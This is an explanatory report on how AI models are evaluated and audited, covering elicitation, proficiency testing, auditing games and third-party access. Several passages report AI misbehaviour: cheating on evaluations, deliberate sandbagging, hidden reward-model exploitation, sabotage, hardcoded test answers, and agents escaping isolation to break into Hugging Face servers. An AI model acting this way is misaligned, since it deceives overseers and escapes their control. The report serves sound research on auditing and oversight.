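Logs record what the model and the graders did, so they can reveal a broken tool or a model that cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release their logs by default, with controls on who can see them to address likely objections about trade secrets, privacy and test answers leaking into training data.

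Somebody still has to interpret the logs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, propose a standard procedure because none existed. Language models can scan more transcripts than people can read, but researchers need to check the models' judgments against human ones. Even complete logs can't show what the tested model would have done with a better prompt.

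In July 2025, AISI introduced an elicitation checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers following it establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix serious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work, so colleagues need not repeat it. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

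The protocol sets a minimum level of effort and should prevent the most obvious cases of under-elicitation, but it can't ensure that two operators find equally good prompts. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

### Proficiency testing

The remedies so far apply to a particular result, but accredited laboratories in other fields also have to show that they can measure correctly. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons between laboratories, as Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) explains. A related standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency tests. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), covers how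 they prepare the test items, check that the items are alike and stable, and evaluate the results.

A common score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value that the organiser assigns to the item, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 11.2 has a z-score of 2.4. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond −3 or 3 calls for corrective action, and anything in between is a warning. According to VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World*, from the Dutch national metrology institute, such scores help to distinguish normal variation from a systematic fault in, say, a laboratory's calibration or handling of samples.

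With an AI model, choosing X is the difficult part. ISO/IEC allows a consensus value, derived from the participants' own results or from those of a few expert laboratories. In the 2024 pilot, if X were the middle of the three scores and σ were 2 points, Singapore's original GSM8K score would have had a z of −2.5, a useful warning about a real fault. On SQuAD 2.0, however, the US would have had a z of 2.6 and the UK −2.1, so the US would have been flagged because it got the most out of the model.

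A better X comes from a system whose answer the organiser knows by construction.

| Measurement | What could serve as X | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | The exact value for a deep linear network | Other networks have different loss landscapes |
| Capability test | A password-locked model's score with the password | Real sandbagging may be harder to overcome |
| Deception probe | The known share of lies in a hidden test set | Planted lies may differ from natural ones |
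| SAE or circuit | The planted features or mechanism of an artificial model | A real model may have no unique answer |

Suppose a locked model scores 60% with its password, and a laboratory without the password gets it to score 48%. If σ is 5 points, z is −2.4, which suggests that the laboratory under-elicits. A score well above 60% would also be suspicious, because the laboratory may have taught the model the task or overlooked cheating.

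An open model has one advantage over a water sample, since every laboratory can receive an identical copy. A model that laboratories reach through a company's servers, however, may change during the test. A good z-score may also overstate how well a laboratory usually performs, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested may assign its best people and take more time than it would on a rushed contract.

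In the joint exercises, the institutes were studying the methods rather than grading one another, so the exercises were not proficiency tests. ISO/IEC treats such collaborative trials separately and says that the participants' competence must be established in advance. In AI evaluation, that competence has not yet been established. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards bodies and accreditation hubs as nascent. When two institutes disagree, it is therefore often unclear whether the method or the laboratory is at fault. An organiser could start by grading laboratories on models with planted answers, which is possible before the field has agreed on how to test real models.

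## Skill, incentives and independence of the operator

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot write working exploits, and a few months later somebody shows that it can. The evaluator may not have known how to get the model to do it, or may have tried several reasonable setups and reported the one that suited the client. An outsider usually can't tell which happened, because poor elicitation and a convenient choice of setup both produce a low score. But the two problems need different remedies. Training, better tools and proficiency tests help an unskilled operator but do little about one who would rather find nothing. Independence removes a motive to report the convenient result, but an independent operator who is bad at elicitation will still miss the ability.

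Many real cases probably lie in between. A broken tool, or a scoring script that rejects correct answers, makes a model look weaker than it is. If a developer's staff read the transcripts when a score is alarmingly high but not when it is comfortably low, they will leave most of these faults in place without deciding to.

### Games with a planted flaw

An auditing game tests how well auditors can find a hidden flaw in a model. One team trains the model to have the flaw, and the auditors look for it without knowing what it is.

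In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They then trained it not to admit this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. Four teams are too few to establish that the data made the difference, since if one team had failed for an unrelated reason, there would have been a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. But later work with AI agents also suggests that access to the data matters. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, interpretability tools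 and a search tool for the training data were the key to success at the same task.

Specialists with good access did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. The opposing team had given the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made their transcripts look suspicious and triggered the deception probes. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the investigators caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

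In a game at Anthropic in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and the output of an automated auditor, and classified all five correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time.

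On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual ones, but those cases disappeared in the averages and the overall summary. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This is good evidence that an expert reader adds something to the tool, but it comes from one expert, who works for the developer and was looking for saboteurs that nobody had trained to hide. The difference between the two games is probably due more to the models than to the auditors, because the team behind the sandbaggers was trying hard to mislead.

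### What the tools add

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. It then made ten guesses and won if any was right.

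With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective added tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format and may reveal what it would hide in conversation. When the agent had to write the opening text itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs it never tried the tool. When a second model wrote a varied set of openings and ran them all, the success rate rose to 58.0%. The technique was the same, so the improvement came from how it was used.

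Tools that examine a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which alters the activations to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

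The agent often failed even when it had accurate evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. SAE latents raised its success from one run in 16 to eight in 16 on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The latents pointed directly to the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

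Some of the apparent benefit of looking inside a model may come from asking it better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients, which trace how each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

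All of these results depend on how researchers planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model voiced its planted bias and how often an auditing agent found that bias without internal tools. A high score in an auditing game may therefore mean that the model voiced its bias readily. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

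### Agents that choose the settings

If the scarce skill is using the tools well, an AI agent might supply it. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, at least one in four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). More runs should have done better, so the copies probably missed the same things, or the combining process failed to recognise some correct answers. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

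Automated tuning has had modest results so far. Zhong and colleagues used an automated research loop to run 78 experiments over about 25 hours, looking for better ways to recover the hidden rules. The loop improved only slightly on the existing gradient method.

Somebody also has to choose an agent's instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested the effect of this choice with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user, a second is the target, and others score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. They measured reward hacking on coding tasks and varied what the auditing model was given to read. In one condition it got a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic. In another it got transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and that benchmark's abstract. The table gives average scores, nearly all from 20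 audits each.

| Auditing model | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

Scores for the same target, Grok 4.5, ranged from 1.3 to 9.1. Most of the increase in the last column came from the abstract, from which the auditing model apparently learned what kind of situation to set up. The effect of the transcripts vanished when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking in different terms, and neither the abstract nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting such audits with several auditing models.

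Agents therefore seem to shift the dependence on experts more than they reduce it. The operator now chooses the auditing model, its reading material and the judges instead of writing each prompt, and can defend these choices just as easily. For example, a developer could add a codebase to make the audit more realistic, which is a legitimate reason, and report a score of 1.3. But another operator can cheaply rerun an agent's audit with different choices, which is hardly possible when a human expert runs it.

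### The arithmetic of a convenient choice

Suppose a safety test gives a risk score, and the developer may release the model if the score is below 40. Different defensible settings give independent scores that follow a normal curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An operator who picks one setting in advance gets a score below 40 about 16% of the time. An operator who tries ten and reports the lowest gets one about 82% of the time:

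1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Four tries give roughly even odds. Real settings often share most of their design, so their scores are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

| Settings tried | Lowest score below 40, independent scores | Lowest score below 40, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

Each of the ten scores is genuine, and anyone who reruns the reported setting may well get the same result. Omitting the other nine misleads the reader. A reader who knew about them could lower the limit to about 29, so that the lowest of ten independent scores would again have a 16% chance of passing. The same reasoning applies to picking the best of many probes.

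An evaluator can also gain from alarming results. A non-profit may attract donors and attention by finding a danger, and a security company may sell the remedy. If such an evaluator tries ten settings and reports the highest score, that score exceeds 60 about 82% of the time. On average, the lowest of ten scores is about 35 and the highest about 65, so two operators with opposite incentives could report very different scores for the same model without fabricating any.

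In a capability test, a bias toward high results is less misleading than a bias toward low ones. A genuine success proves that the model has the ability, however many setups the operator tried, although it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see that ability. In tests of behaviour, such as reward hacking or deception, an extreme result in either direction may mainly reflect how long the operator searched.

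### Criticism of company reports

In 2025, a critic compared the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The companies seldom explained why their results were reassuring. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its report, but OpenAI still placed the model below its high-risk threshold without saying what result would have put it above. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests on dangerous weapons but gave no human scores for comparison.

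The critic also accused the companies of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on a single attempt by its model. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

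The companies have some answers to these concerns. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and had admitted that some earlier tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it believed the effect was small. Google DeepMind made its correction itself. OpenAI openly said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Companies also have good reasons to withhold details, since a published biology test can spread dangerous information and its answers can end up in the training data of later models. Weak elicitation can be acceptable if the company sets its threshold low enough to leave a safety margin.

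The complaint about missing explanations seems stronger than the one about elicitation, because a company can say which result would change its mind without revealing anything dangerous. The evidence on elicitation is patchier, and the critic admitted to picking the examples by hand because the public information did not allow a systematic check. The RE-Bench gap could have come from less skill, less effort or a different setup, and the published scores don't show which. Companies that publish no results escape this scrutiny, so counting visible faults would be unfair to the more open ones.

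### Honest analysts who disagree

Other fields have tested experts more directly. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether players with dark skin were more likely to receive red cards. Most of the 61 analysts on these teams had a doctorate. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

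The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread in their results. Nobody had a commercial interest in the answer, so removing conflicts of interest would not have made these teams agree.

The parallel is close for SAEs and circuits, where a competent analyst also faces many defensible choices and has no known correct answer to check them against. It is weaker for capability tests. If one team gets a model to break into a computer and 28 others fail, the successful team has shown that the model can do it, provided the model didn't cheat. Skill also makes an obvious difference in elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows showed.

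AI analysts show the same pattern, and they cost very little to run. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short statement of belief, such as that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap. They disagreed even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any effect.

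An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw only the kind of summary a published paper would contain, so they could not see the other 99 models. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the ten tries in the earlier example would cost around $17.

As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. In the earlier example, a score of 35 has an m-value of about 7%. They estimate m-values by having agents run many analyses and log every one. When they applied this method to human teams' analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% of the human results fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could ordinary differences in how people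 and agents work.

How much an AI agent's conclusions shift depends on how it is instructed. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards. When they encouraged agents to look for support for the hypothesis, the share that reported support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Merely telling agents that it was plausible had a much smaller effect. Their AI auditor, which had access to the full transcripts, caught many of the worst cases, rejecting 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions.

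Some agents do not readily cherry-pick results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested an instruction to select the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent, but only from 23.4% to 24.7% for another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that began with marketable claims and dropped them for negative results, although seven of 11 respondents had expected cherry-picking. An operator who lets an agent choose the settings should therefore publish the agent's instructions with the result.

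### Experts who know who hired them

A client can influence an expert without asking for anything. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The deception included a hint of further work if the consultation went well, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

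Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The effect was stronger on the scale that requires more judgement, such as deciding whether an offender is "glib". On the more mechanical scale, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four cases. Not every expert showed the bias, as the Association for Psychological Science notes. But the experts were poor judges of their own objectivity. When Murrie and colleagues later sent them the scores and asked who was most vulnerable to such bias, they typically named people unlike themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

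An AI evaluator who must decide whether a transcript shows deception has similar room for judgement. A fixed scoring script, like the more mechanical scale, should leave less room for it, but the evaluator still chooses the prompts and the budget. A developer's own staff may face more pressure than the participants in the experiment, since their salaries and shares can depend on a release. In court, the other side can hire its own expert, but usually nobody pays a second AI evaluator to argue that the first was too lenient.

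### Changing who pays

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The remaining plants kept the old system.

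Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. Duflo and colleagues found that the plants audited under the new system also reduced their emissions. Because assignment, payment and rechecking all changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed on its own.

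Of the three studies, this one most resembles the situation of a commercial AI evaluator, whom a developer may choose, pay and decline to hire again. But pollution readings are much easier to recheck, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney and expose a false reading, while a second AI evaluator may get a different score for a legitimate reason. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for changing incentives in capability tests, where a second evaluator can demonstrate an ability the first missed, than in work on circuits or SAEs, where a disagreement may not show that either evaluator was wrong.

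Random assignment also needs a supply of competent evaluators. Suppose skilled evaluators detect a dangerous ability 90% of the time and unskilled ones 30% of the time. If two in ten evaluators are skilled, random assignment would detect the ability 42% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). A skilled evaluator who reported only half of their findings, to please the developer, would still report the ability 45% of the time. Random assignment would do better only if more than a quarter of evaluators were skilled.

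## Access and contracts in third-party audits

AI companies mostly choose who checks them, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a one-off contract that the developer and the evaluator negotiate in confidence. The developer can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the public learns about it. Sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was.

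### How a test is arranged

The request for a third-party audit usually comes from the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company seeks outside tests to back up its safety claims, catch blind spots and build trust.

According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays third-party evaluators with money or subsidised computing, never ties payment to the result, and reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky material. METR is funded by donations, though it accepts free model access and tokens from AI companies.

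Evaluators often get very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most tests. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has, but it can hardly build a new harness or repeat failed runs.

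Auditors' right to publish has improved. METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* advises against calling them audits. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR its most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and none could veto the public report. But each could redact its own confidential information, and could quit silently before approving the use of any of it, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left.

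METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and some judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That rule is reasonable, but an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have chosen a different one. These relationships still leave room for criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided confidential material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

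### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public account of access and contract terms for audits comes from an incident investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got around their isolation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR urged independent investigations of such incidents and that OpenAI announced it would work with METR.

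Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how training had produced the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could state at the top of its report whether the redactions mattered.

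The original plan allowed only two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR estimates that it received a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where they coordinated. The final report is much stronger than the original terms would have allowed, but OpenAI provided the additional data at its own discretion.

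OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved in the attack, so METR could not run its own tests on it. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that this model had misled METR. OpenAI supplied the data, the computing and the main tool for analysing the data.

METR also writes that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation. Until AI has an equivalent, the realistic alternative to such terms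 may be no outside investigation.

### Five kinds of operator

| Operator | Skill | Access | Computing budget | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Full | Largest | Lowest |
| Commercial evaluator | Strong in a speciality, such as hacking | Set by contract | Often depends on the client | Needs repeat business |
| Non-profit | Strong in agent tests | Set by agreement, sometimes with raw reasoning | Donations and free credits | No fee, but needs goodwill |
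| Academics | Invent many of the methods | Full for open models, little for closed ones | Usually small | Often high, unless they need a company's access |
| Government institute | Broad, with national security expertise | Early access, mostly voluntary | Public money | No fee, but political priorities |

A developer's management can reorganise its testers whenever it likes, without giving outsiders a say. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each risk all report to its head of safety.

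A developer has good reason to hire a specialist such as Irregular for hacking tests, but a commercial evaluator with few possible clients has a lot to lose by upsetting one.

Among non-profits, METR reports unusually deep access in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's access has been more mixed. It gets reasoning traces from OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues note that it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

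OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* offered safety researchers access to models before release. Academics can apply to programmes like this, which let them query a model, but many of the methods they invent require access to its internals.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers, but in 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, including weaknesses in foreign AI systems. A government institute does not depend on a developer's fees, but a change of policy can redirect its work.

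No single operator has both the developer's knowledge and an outsider's freedom. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, an academic who knows how to tune an SGLD sampler could join a team that has the security arrangements to work inside a company.

### The access each method needs

Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sees only outputs and perhaps the written reasoning, from grey-box access, which adds some view of the internals or the ability to fine-tune. White-box access opens up the activations, gradients and training process. From these they build three access levels:

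- **AL1** provides black-box access with basic information about training and safeguards. It includes versions of the model without safety training, checkpoints, reasoning traces and the ability to switch off safety filters, for at least 20 business days.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, the probabilities of output tokens, and details of the developer's own tests.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, training with a custom loss, the developer's full test reports and more than 20 business days.

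They match these levels to the EU code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". In their view, a week of access does not meet even AL1, and companies could clearly reach AL2 today.

The table applies the levels to the methods in earlier sections.

| Method | What the operator needs | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent test | Many queries, a version that does not refuse, reasoning traces, a large token budget | AL1 |
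| Elicitation by fine-tuning | Training on the operator's own examples | AL2 |
| Deception probe | Activations at one or more layers | AL3 |
| SAE | Activations for millions of tokens | AL3 |
| Circuit | Activations it can read and replace, and gradients | AL3 |
| LLC estimate | Weights, gradients and permission to run its own sampler | AL3 |

Charnock and colleagues classify limited access to activations as grey-box, but do not list activations under AL2. They also found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. As far as public information shows, then, only the developer can run most of the interpretability methods on its closed models. An outside expert who thinks a sampler's step size looks wrong can say so, but has no way to rerun the sampler with a better one.

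AL2 would already make some behavioural tests more precise. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a particular short answer. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 2,500 answers to estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate it in one pass. This method doesn't help with long agent tasks, where success can take countless forms.

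For agents, computing power is more likely to be the limit, and none of the three levels sets a token budget. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher. An investigator who wanted to try several prompts on the whole set would have to wait that long for each one.

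Access levels describe what the developer gives the evaluator but set no standard for the evaluator's skill. An inexperienced team with AL3 access could get more settings wrong than it could with less access.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover access, method and the choice of auditor. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

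| Level | Duration | Main methods | Who audits | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Private tests through an interface, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | One organisation or small team | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation |
| AAL-2 | Months | Repeating some of the developer's tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Accredited organisations, perhaps with specialists | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
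| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box tests, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors under an oversight body | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Independent teams, probably with government | Evasion techniques that nobody anticipated |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. By these estimates, the free credits METR used at OpenAI were worth about as much as an AAL-1 audit.

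They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own metrics, elicitation techniques and criteria for success. This freedom matters because repeating a sample of the developer's tests, as AAL-2 requires, does not show whether the developer chose good settings. Auditors should also document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, and pre-registration could help guard against bias.

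The independence rules get stricter at higher levels. From AAL-2, they include waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equally would earn 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven such clients to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but, because many experts own shares in AI companies, would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

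The competence requirements are the least developed. Auditors must have "deep expertise" and, from AAL-2, accreditation, but the field has no agreed criteria for a good audit that an accreditor could apply. Proficiency tests on models with planted answers could fill part of this gap. Without them, a high AAL guarantees that the auditor had the time and access to find a problem, but not the skill. Several of the report's many authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to give its requirements some scrutiny.

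### Security objections to deeper access

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal a model's design. The last layer of a language model turns a vector of h numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores therefore all lie in a space of h dimensions, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out h, which is a trade secret. An evaluator that serves several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A version of the model without safety training would be dangerous if malicious users obtained it.

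Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their seven categories are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after the test. They rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from plain queries to the computing infrastructure. They then match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

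The controls follow familiar security principles by giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues also propose shared terms for access, common security standards and regular updates as threats change. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops, so the severity ratings may reflect developers' concerns. But a shared list of risks makes it harder for a company to refuse access by citing "security" without naming the risk.

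Evaluators have adopted their own confidentiality controls. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename.

A more technical option is a secure enclave, protected hardware that can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this, though only with small systems outside normal use. An enclave would also protect the evaluator, because a developer that sees the test questions could train on them.

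Some tuned methods may need to expose less of the model than the access levels suggest. For an LLC estimate, the evaluator could send the sampler settings to the developer's servers and get back only the loss trace. For a probe, it could send the probe's weights and get back one score per reply. In both cases, the model's weights would stay with the developer. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the requested computation. It could test this by including a small network with a known LLC among its requests, but a developer determined to cheat could treat that network differently.

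### Guidance from the developer

Security controls leave open the question of who should choose the settings. A developer knows from training its model which tools and prompts get the best performance from it, and an evaluator with a week to test can't rediscover all of this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation, and asked anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex.

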